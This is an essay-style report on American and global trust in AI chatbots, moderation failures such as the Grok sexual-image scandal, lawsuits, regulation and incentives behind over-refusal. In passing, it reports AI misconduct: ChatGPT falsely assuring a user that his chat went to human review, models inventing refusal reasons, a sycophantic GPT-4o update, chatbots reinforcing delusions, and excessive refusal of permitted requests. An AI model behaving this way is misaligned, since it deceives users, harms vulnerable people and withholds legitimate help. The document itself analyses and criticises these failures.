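American polls mostly ask about AI in general. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. People could agree with this because they fear a machine takeover or because they want a person to read their appeals, so the result doesn't show which kind of human oversight they support.

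It's also unclear whom Americans would trust to exercise that control. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article for *Time* (Johnson, 2026), says most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests either. The companies already make the rules, so they will probably continue to if people distrust them and politicians about equally.

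The Pew Research Center has the longest record of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes Americans more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to half since. It was 52% again in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*.

Nearly all of the rise therefore came before the flattering GPT-4o update, Adam Raine's death and Tumbler Ridge. Those failures may still have had an effect, since people who were already more concerned than excited could have become much more concerned without changing their answer. Some groups did change. Concern has been growing among young adults, as Park found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), partly because they expect AI to take jobs.

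Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026 and found sharp increases in the shares who expected AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years. More people also worried that AI was moving too fast (Park, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*). Schools and the environment have little to do with moderation, so a provider could fix every fault in its reviews and appeals without changing these numbers much.

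Another poll from the same month suggests that opinion of AI had recently improved. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably at the start of October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The two polls are compatible, because opinion can improve over a month and still be worse than a year earlier. Some of the improvement may be noise. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference.

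The broadest evidence from outside North America is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. They found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Trust was higher in emerging economies than in rich ones. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, people were using AI more but trusting it less and worrying about it more. Euronews reported in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) that people trust the companies even less than the technology.

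### What users complain about

Polls can only record answers to the questions pollsters think to ask, so researchers have studied what people choose to write about AI on Reddit.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers 230,576 posts written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators labeled a sample, and GPT-5.1 labeled the rest. Trust appeared in 31% of the posts, distrust in 26% and both in 1%, while the others expressed neither. The balance shifted around big product announcements, but trust usually remained slightly more common than distrust.

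In posts about trust, people cared far more about whether the software worked than about whether its maker behaved well. About 95% of the posts that expressed trust mentioned competence, and 11% mentioned integrity. Among posts that expressed distrust, 88% mentioned unreliability and 16% mentioned malicious intent. Most writers based their view on their own experience. They mentioned the companies more often to explain distrust than to explain trust.

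These results probably understate how much people care about a company's conduct. Both the models and the people who labelled the posts were good at spotting competence but bad at spotting integrity, which the human labellers often disagreed about. The study's idea of trust is also loose. One of its examples of a trusting post comes from someone who loves having ChatGPT explain things as if to a medieval noble. Enjoying the product in this way is weak evidence that they would rely on it for anything they couldn't check.

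A larger study, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), covers only harm. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, used Google's Gemini to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found about 575,000 that described harm from AI or fear of it. Their software grouped the complaints into 12 categories without starting from an existing list. One category, on moderation, covers wrongful bans, the blocking of harmless content, rule changes that users had no say in, and the lack of any human to appeal to.

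The size of that category isn't a good guide to how often these things happen. The researchers told their software to leave out posts that contained only generic complaints about account access or company policy, which is how an angry person might well describe a wrongful ban. The filter made ordinary mistakes too. In a check of 100 posts, 15 of the 50 that it had kept weren't about AI harm, while it had missed one among the 50 it had rejected. The researchers report a recall of 97%. But the filter rejected about nine times as many posts as it kept, so if one in 50 of all the rejected posts was a miss, the true recall would be nearer 80%. (A single post is a shaky basis for any estimate.)

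The study is more useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody was counting. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist and talked about intrusive thoughts. They later deleted their account. They had done nothing illegal but were terrified that the chats would leak or that someone would flag them to the police. No incident database would include this case, because there was no incident to record. It is still a harm of monitoring, and the provider can't see it because the user has left.

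### Staying and leaving

Leaving a service is the clearest way for users to show dissatisfaction, but it is hard to measure from outside because providers rarely publish their cancellation figures. The scandal over sexualised images made with Grok and the disclosures about Tumbler Ridge caused a lot of public anger, but there is little good public evidence of how many people cancelled Grok or ChatGPT as a result.

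A service's published subscriber count can rise even while people are leaving in protest. Suppose a service with 10 million subscribers normally gains 500,000 and loses 300,000 a month, and a scandal raises the losses to 400,000. It still grows by 100,000 that month, so its chief executive can truthfully announce a record number of subscribers, even though the scandal drove away 100,000 people. Download counts are even less informative, because a scandal also publicizes the app. Some people will install it out of curiosity, and some will install an image generator to make the kind of images that caused the scandal.

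What people say about leaving a service isn't reliable either. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Andrew Perrin's *Americans are changing their relationship with Facebook* (2018) reported on a Pew survey of American users taken a few months later. In the past year, 42% said they had taken a break of several weeks or more and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phone. Yet Facebook's own count of daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018. Some of those people must have come back, kept using the website or been replaced by new users. Because the question covered a full year, some had also left before the scandal.

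People may also keep using a service but become more guarded. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell suddenly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet. Wikipedia kept its readers, but some of them apparently stopped reading about subjects that might look suspicious. If chatbot users did the same after learning about police referrals, the novelist might keep her subscription but stop asking about rifles, and ChatGPT's usage figures would hardly change.

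### When tighter moderation breaks trust

In February 2023, thousands of people who used the companion app Replika lost something they valued when the company tightened its rules. Users name and shape the companion they talk to, and many paid for a version that would take part in erotic role-play. Early that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and vulnerable people. Around the same time, the company removed erotic role-play for everyone without warning, and companions that had been affectionate the day before began changing the subject.

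De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied users' reaction to the update in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using experiments and posts from Replika's Reddit community. Many users felt that their companion had become someone else. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In the experiments, Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than other products they owned.

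The company gave way in late March and restored the feature for people who had joined before February. New users didn't get it.

Providers can be justified in tightening their rules. Weeks before the change, *Vice* had reported that some Replika users were complaining of unwanted sexual advances from their companions, so for them stricter moderation was overdue. The company also made several objectionable choices at once. It removed a feature that people had paid for, gave no notice and altered a character they were attached to. A study of this one event can't show which of these caused the harm. OpenAI's decision to shelve erotica in ChatGPT disappointed some adults, but nobody lost a companion because ChatGPT has never offered it.

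The same thing has happened since with a model that OpenAI had safety reasons to replace. Rowe and colleagues found about 8,500 posts about grief over AI companions, half of them in three communities devoted to ChatGPT and Character.AI. The number of posts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. The number rose again in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. It rose less when Character.AI announced its ban on minors and when it later phased out older models.

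Some of what GPT-4o's users missed was probably the flattery that OpenAI had been trying to correct. This puts a provider in an awkward position, because users can experience a safety improvement as a betrayal. But not all the complaints came from people who valued the chatbot as a companion. One person wrote that they didn't want an AI friend and just missed the old model's tone. Rowe and colleagues recommend advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a way to export old chats. These measures are inexpensive, and none would require OpenAI to keep an unsafe model running.

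### Why people use what they don't trust

Gillespie and colleagues found that 66% of people use AI regularly and 46% are willing to trust it, so between 20% and 54% use it regularly without being willing to trust it. American polls show the same pattern. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people disliked AI companies and their leaders but used AI for questions about health and household budgets. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes rising use alongside scepticism about the companies.

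Part of the explanation is that many uses don't require trust. A programmer who runs code Claude wrote will soon find out whether it works. Someone who asks ChatGPT for ten cat names loses nothing if the answers are bad. The growing number of Americans who get news from chatbots is harder to explain this way, since 57% of them say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Perhaps they check what matters to them, or think other sources are no better.

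People can also trust the product without trusting the company. The Reddit posts suggest that users judge a chatbot mainly by its competence, which they see every day, while they almost never see how the company handles flags. A moderation failure may therefore change their opinion of OpenAI without changing their opinion of ChatGPT's help with spreadsheets. Some users also have little choice about which chatbot they use, because their employer may require a particular one or they may have two years of work stored in it.

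Young adults took up AI earlier than older adults, and they are also the most likely to think that it will be bad for society and for themselves, according to McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. A student who believes that AI will ruin her job prospects may still use it for an essay because everyone else in her class does.

People may keep relying on a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and it navigated badly for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the marked exit they had come in by. People's behavior under pressure may reveal very little about what they think of a system.

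### Does one failure damage every provider?

Many people couldn't say which company makes which chatbot, so a scandal at one provider might hurt the others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested a version of this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Participants read about a mistake that either an AI system or a human official had made in a public service, such as the handling of benefits. They then judged how likely a different AI system, or a different official, was to make mistakes.

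Participants generalised more from the machine's mistake than from the official's, apparently because they thought of AI systems as all much the same but saw officials as individuals. A general dislike of algorithms didn't explain the result.

Some generalising from one chatbot's failure to others makes sense, although the paper's subtitle says that people "overgeneralize". Providers train their models in similar ways on similar text, and hundreds of products can use the same model. When government investigators tried to get help with planning an attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the safeguards failed on all four, so anyone who had assumed after the first failure that the others would fail too would have been right.

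The experiments are limited because participants were judging unnamed government systems they would never use. People who talk to Claude every day may not think less of it because of a failure by Grok. But if transference does occur among chatbots, it weakens the reward for being careful, because a company that spends heavily on reviewers bears part of the damage caused by a competitor that doesn't, and the competitor escapes that part. Careful providers would then have a selfish reason to support common rules.

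A mistake can also make people abandon software that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to bet money on it or on a human forecaster. Those participants were less likely to choose the algorithm than those who hadn't watched it, even when they had seen it beat the human. After a few well-publicised wrongful bans, users might similarly demand that people make every decision, and get more wrongful bans as a result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting adults name their own trusted contact may have a similar effect, because it gives them some control over a system they can't inspect.

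### Apologies, explanations and repairs

How well an apology works depends on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the tax rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. People seem to accept that an incompetent person can learn, but they take a dishonest act as a sign of character, and an apology confirms that the person did it.

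OpenAI's response to Tumbler Ridge has followed this pattern. Altman apologised for the failure to alert the police, which looks like an error of judgement, while the company flatly denied that its public relations chief was involved in the decision, which would look like bad character. This doesn't show whether the denial is true, because the company would have reason to make it whether innocent or guilty. Kim and colleagues also found that denial does worse than apology if evidence of guilt emerges later, and the lawsuits may well produce internal documents.

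Deception does lasting damage to trust. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had participants play repeated rounds of a game in which they could entrust money to a partner, who could return a share or keep it all. After the partner had kept the money for a few rounds, trust recovered if he then behaved well consistently, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. If he had also lied about his intentions, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a promise and good behaviour. This suggests that ChatGPT's false assurance to Allan Brooks that it had sent his conversation for human review may have damaged his trust in OpenAI more than silence would have. A model that invents reasons for its refusals may damage users' trust in the same way.

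Experiments with machines are even less encouraging. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), people worked with a robot that kept making mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied responsibility. None of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and denial was the least effective. In a simulated evacuation, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) found that a robot's apology or promise did little to restore trust straight after its mistake, but did restore it when people had to decide whether to follow the robot again. If this carries over to chatbots, a company would do better to explain a corrected fault inside the product, when a user is about to rely on it, than in a blog post the week after the failure.

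The participants in these experiments were strangers playing a money game, where the stakes are small compared with a death. They may forgive far more easily than the grieving parents in Tumbler Ridge.

The larger problem for providers is that users can't see most repairs. Anyone who opened ChatGPT could notice that OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o, but nobody could tell from using it that the company had changed its criteria for police referrals. The partner in the money game won back trust because the other player saw how much money came back each round. A user who has never written anything alarming gets no such evidence about referrals, however long she uses the service.

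## How governments, courts and customers respond to failures

A user who doubts a provider's fixes can do little except stop using the service. Courts and regulators can demand documents and money from the provider, large customers can cancel contracts, and some governments can block the service altogether. Several governments used these powers against Grok in 2026, after it generated huge numbers of sexual images of real people.

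### The Grok scandal

Grok works inside the social network X and on its own website and app, all owned by Elon Musk's companies. In December 2025 its provider, xAI (now SpaceXSI), gave every user tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People could ask Grok to alter a photograph of someone else, and Grok posted the result on X as a public reply. By the end of the month, many were using it to sexualise photographs of women, and some of children, without consent.

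The company had plenty of warning, because the news site 404 Media had reported similar misuse in May 2025. Its usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, so the main gap was in detection and enforcement. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

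The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days, starting on 29 December. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Only about 100 of the sampled images were sexualised and appeared to show children, so sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

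Vergnolle treats 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material. This goes further than the estimate supports, because the Center's category was broader than most legal definitions and age is hard to judge from a picture. But the estimate also leaves out everything people made on Grok's own site and app, or on X after 8 January.

Bloomberg reported a separate count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour on X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The Center's figure works out at about 11,000 an hour. The counts used different definitions and covered different days, but both imply well over 100,000 images a day.

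SpaceXSI says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. But misusing it often took only a simple written request, and Grok posted the results where any employee could see them. Virginia's attorney general argues that for the companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", because they drew users to a product that lagged behind its rivals.

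### What changed in Grok

On 9 January 2026 the company stopped Grok from posting images on X in reply to people who didn't pay for a subscription. Payment makes users easier to identify and probably deters some of them, but the limit also gave people a reason to subscribe to get a dangerous feature. It did more to hide the images than to prevent them, because anyone could still use the editing button on X or Grok's own site or app.

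Five days later the company announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people into revealing clothing. On 26 January CBS News reported that they still could. By 19 March only paying subscribers could make images on Grok's own site and app, but in June *Wired* found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed on the 16th. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia's block lasted 12 days and Indonesia's lasted 22. A block gives a government immediate leverage without a trial, and xAI made its larger change within days of the first two. But a block also cuts off people who use the service for ordinary tasks, such as writing letters or code.

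It is hard to say how much the blocks achieved, because by 14 January the company also faced British and Californian investigations and worldwide condemnation, any of which might have been enough to produce the same result. Malaysia and the Philippines had already restored access when CBS News found the feature still working elsewhere. The company may have applied stricter settings in those two countries, but governments that rely on a company's promise need to test the product afterwards.

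### Investigations of Grok

Other governments opened investigations, but their powers varied widely. French prosecutors and police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he didn't attend. By March, Irish police had 244 investigations open into images made with Grok. Japan's government asked X for improvements but got no reply for more than a week. Japan's AI law has no penalties for ignoring such a request. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law.

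The European Commission may have the most power over X. The Digital Services Act allows it to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission opened its investigation in January 2026 and had not closed it by 3 December.

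Ten months is a long time for a case in which much of the material is almost certainly illegal, even though a careful investigation takes time and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. Vergnolle reasonably asks what the Commission could achieve against more disputed harms, such as disinformation, if it can't get results here.

In the United States, a woman sued in January after users altered photographs of her, three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the city of Baltimore followed. On 23 November, nearly a year after the images first appeared on X in large numbers, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws.

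### What lawsuits can compel

A court can award damages and order a company to change its product. It can also make the company hand over internal documents, which outsiders can rarely get otherwise. Bond reports that NPR counted more than 30 lawsuits filed before 2 September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, most of them against OpenAI. Plaintiffs filed another 30 that day, all about Tumbler Ridge. The total roughly doubled without any new failure, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often moderation fails.

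By February, a California court had coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Such cases usually combine several legal theories. Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the company was careful. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Plaintiffs also claim that companies failed to warn users of dangers or misled them about safety.

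Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services, so a provider's liability can depend on whether a court treats its chatbot as a product. The leading decision came in May 2025, in a case Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI and Google. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design. She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker because it had allegedly helped build its technology into the app (summarised by the law firm Winston & Strawn). If other courts follow her, a provider that helps a business build a chatbot through its developer interface could share liability for harm the chatbot causes.

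The companies had also argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Futurism quotes Conway's reply that they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She left the question open because she was ruling on whether the case could continue. Other judges don't have to follow her decision, which no higher court reviewed because the case settled in January 2026.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. In the California cases, it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". It has also asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had allegedly consulted ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It had earlier argued that it couldn't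 have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another case, Google similarly argues that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

OpenAI's argument about factual information is partly persuasive. A library isn't liable if a murderer reads its books, and providers would refuse a great many harmless questions if they were liable for every crime committed with true information they supplied. The argument is weaker if a chatbot combines the facts into a plan for someone who has revealed that he wants to commit a crime.

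AI companies may also rely on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. It should protect them less than it protects Facebook, because the company's own model writes the chatbot's replies. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a suit against Google over false statements its AI made about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

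A plaintiff who gets past all this must still prove that the company owed a duty of care and that its conduct caused the harm, according to a defence-side analysis on Mondaq. Causation may be the hardest part in cases like Adam Raine's, where OpenAI says Raine had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT.

Plaintiffs who allege a defective design often have to show that a safer design was feasible. The National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that developers can't explain precisely why a model chooses one word over another. That makes it hard to identify the defective part of a model. Moderation is easier to criticise because somebody decided which classifier scores would trigger human review and whether parents would be alerted. Lawsuits may therefore put more pressure on these safeguards than on the model itself.

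A settlement can remove much of a lawsuit's public benefit. Character.AI and Google settled, so other providers and parents won't learn from a trial what the companies' internal documents might have shown about the app's safeguards.

### State attorneys general

A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can demand documents before suing and doesn't need a bereaved family as a client. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena covered subjects including advertising, health data, minors, older users and internal policies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). One state leads such an investigation and shares the evidence with the others, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. OpenAI therefore can't avoid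 scrutiny by satisfying one state, but the public learns little until a state files a complaint.

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, without waiting for the coalition. Its 83-page complaint also names Sam Altman and treats ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web (2026)). The state's attorney general is running a separate criminal investigation over the university shooting. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's safety claims with its alleged failures. One such claim, quoted by PPC Land, is an advertisement promising parents "always-on teen safety protections".

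Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), they allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches users to harm themselves or others. Seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, while Oregon's and Virginia's are Democrats, so this is one of the few AI issues on which officials from both parties are suing.

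Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November and asked for at least $2.035 billion. The state alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm parental consent for users under 18, that teenagers can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and that the company misrepresents ChatGPT as safe for children. Attorney General Dan Rayfield said that no particular incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). OpenAI responded that it would keep building safeguards and wanted policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company".

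The eight states suing OpenAI rely mostly on consumer protection law, which has already succeeded against Meta. A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from Newsroom America). Under consumer protection law, a state can focus on what the company said and knew, and doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

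The disadvantage is that a company can reduce this kind of risk by promising less or making its safety pages vaguer, which would leave parents worse informed. If OpenAI had never told parents it would alert them to a crisis, Oregon would have one fewer statement to call false. Consumer laws usually ban unfair practices as well as false claims, so vagueness wouldn't protect a company completely.

The eight states also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. This demand has almost nothing to do with how ChatGPT answers a distressed teenager. A judge in Iowa or Montana would be poorly placed to decide what counts as aligned.

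### What the rules require

Lawmakers can set duties before anyone gets hurt. The main laws cover different chatbots, and few of them require anyone to read a conversation.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Main duties | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Services that host content, and ChatGPT as a search engine | Assess and reduce risks, undergo audits | Staff must supervise appeals, but only on platforms that publish users' content |
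| EU AI Act | Chatbots in general | Tell people they are talking to a machine | Required for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| UK Online Safety Act | Those that search the web or let users share content with each other | Assess risks, act on illegal content, protect children | Official codes ask large or risky services to train and resource moderators |
| California's companion chatbot law | Those that can sustain a relationship with a user | Crisis protocol, reminders, yearly reports | None |
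| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Chatbots as well as social media | Safety plan, crisis response | Users in crisis directed to a service staffed by people |

By the start of September 2026, the European Commission had designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act, bringing the number of services with extra duties to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Companies have four months to comply, so OpenAI's new duties should start around the end of the year. The Act bars platforms, but not search engines, from letting software alone decide appeals. If the Commission treats ChatGPT only as a search engine, a user who appeals a ban may not be entitled to a human decision.

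Simões (2026), in *Criar nudez falsa com IA já é ilegal na Europa*, reported on 2 December that the EU now prohibits sexual images made with AI without consent. The ban is a direct response to the Grok scandal. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission hasn't yet enforced the old ones against X. Her argument is strongest for the version of Grok built into X, which the Digital Services Act already covered.

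Regulation is weaker for smaller services. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, although only eight had such images online at the time. Most of this harm comes from small sites, often outside Europe, to which the Act's strictest duties don't apply. A ban on the tools legally covers these sites, but enforcing it abroad will be difficult.

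Shultz and colleagues also point out that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. A deadline helps a victim who finds one image, but it would have done little about Grok in January. At 6,700 images an hour, more than 320,000 others would have appeared before the first had to come down. Rules written for social media posts are a poor fit for model providers, because a provider can prevent an image from being generated at all.

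The British Online Safety Act has a similar problem. Parliament wrote it for social media and search engines, so a chatbot that only interacts with one user at a time may fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. It opened an investigation into X on 12 January.

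California's chatbot law, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires companies to have and publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user every three hours to take a break and remind them that the chatbot isn't human. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. A referral count is easy to collect, but a company could raise it by giving a helpline number to everyone who mentions sadness.

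In Canada, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns against focusing on reports to the police, because this raises privacy problems and neglects how companies design their chatbots. It proposes requiring risk assessments, published plans and independent enforcement instead. This seems right for most failures. For example, a proper risk assessment might have caught a chatbot's tendency to flatter delusional users before release, which a reporting rule does nothing to address.

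### Schools, employers, app stores and insurers

A large customer can write conditions into a contract, such as a right to audit the provider or a promise to report failures within a day. A business that uses a developer interface can often switch to another model in an afternoon. There is little public evidence that customers negotiate such conditions, or that many have dropped a chatbot because its moderation failed, but most have no reason to announce a cancelled contract.

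The Grok scandal led to few known cancellations. The British House of Commons committee on women and equalities stopped using X in January, but it had used X to post its news, not as software it relied on. Canada's AI minister said the country wasn't considering a ban on X. On 12 January, while two countries were blocking Grok, the US defence secretary announced that the Pentagon would start using it, the Associated Press reported. A customer that wants help with its own documents may not care what the same model does for the public.

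New York City's school system acted quickly, blocking ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023 over worries about learning, safety and accuracy, but it reversed the decision in May. Samsung restricted chatbots the same year after employees pasted in confidential code. Neither decision followed a failure to catch a dangerous user, so both are better evidence of concerns about cheating and confidentiality than of how customers respond to moderation failures.

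App stores have more power over providers than almost any other private business, because a provider whose app is removed from the iPhone's store loses a large share of its users. In January 2026 campaigners and three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok, arguing that both broke the stores' rules. Both apps appear to have stayed available. Apple did remove the blogging app Tumblr in November 2018, after child abuse material got through Tumblr's filters. Tumblr banned almost all adult content within weeks, and its software wrongly flagged many harmless pictures.

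Insurers may matter more. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI harms from a business's general liability policy. In July, Claims Journal reported growing interest in AI exclusions. A school whose policy has such a clause would itself have to pay for any harm its homework chatbot caused, which might persuade it to demand better safeguards or drop the chatbot. But insurers are reacting to uncertainty about AI in general, and the exclusions don't reward a provider for moderating well.

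### Does outside pressure work?

Companies have often changed their products after lawsuits, official action or public anger. The table compares six cases, including some from earlier sections.

| Failure | Outside response | Company's change | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika exposed children and vulnerable people to sexual content | Order from Italy's data protection authority | Removed erotic role-play, then restored it for existing users | The authority still found faulty age checks and fined the company €5 million in 2025 |
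| Teenagers became dangerously attached to Character.AI's chatbots | Families' lawsuits | Stopped users under 18 from chatting | Little public evidence |
| A ChatGPT update flattered users | Users' complaints | Withdrew the update within days | One researcher later found a newer model much safer |
| ChatGPT responded badly to suicidal teenagers | Lawsuits from families and states | Parental alerts and a teen version | Common Sense Media got no alerts in its main test, which OpenAI disputes |
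| OpenAI didn't report the Tumbler Ridge attacker | Lawsuits and pressure from Canada's government | Says it uses more flexible criteria for referrals | None published, and OpenAI is resisting an order for documents |
| Grok made sexual images of real people | Blocks, investigations and lawsuits | Charged for access and restricted edits of real people | CBS News and *Wired* found remaining problems |

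Some of these changes had substance. OpenAI had known for years that teenagers used ChatGPT, but it introduced parental controls only after the Raines sued. The company was already working on teen safety and might have introduced the controls eventually anyway, but the timing suggests that the lawsuit at least sped up their release. The effect of outside pressure is clearer in the Grok case, because xAI had ignored months of complaints but changed the product within two weeks of a worldwide outcry.

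Pressure seems to lead to announcements much more often than to working safeguards. Outsiders tested the changes to Replika, ChatGPT's teen protections and Grok, and found problems each time. These tests may be unrepresentative, because journalists and campaigners look for failures and rarely write about safeguards that work. Still, governments could require an independent test before lifting a block or settling a case, and another six months later.

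The opposing argument is that pressure makes companies block too much and lawmakers act too fast. The incentives behind excessive blocking can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the chance that answering a request leads to serious harm, *L* what that harm would cost the provider in damages, and *B* what the provider loses by refusing a legitimate request. Ignoring other costs, the provider refuses whenever

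*p* × *L* > *B*.

Suppose that the damages are $1 million, which matches the real harm, and that a refusal costs the provider one cent in lost business. The provider will refuse any request with more than one chance in 100 million of causing the harm. But if an answer is worth a dollar to the user, it would be better to refuse only above one in a million. Every request between those two levels gets a refusal although answering it would do more good than harm. (These figures are invented.)

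Having no liability is also a bad idea, because if *L* is zero in the same formula, the provider has no financial reason to refuse anything, however dangerous. Liability provides that reason, but it also leads providers to refuse too much, because users who are wrongly refused almost never sue. Courts and regulators could partly correct this by giving providers more reason to avoid wrongful refusals, for example by making them publish how often they refuse permitted requests.

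In 2018 the United States passed FOSTA, a law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution, and it changed what millions of people could post. Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days of the final vote in Congress, including the parts where people were only looking for a date. Yet three years later the Government Accountability Office found that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence, which legislators had considered urgent, only once.

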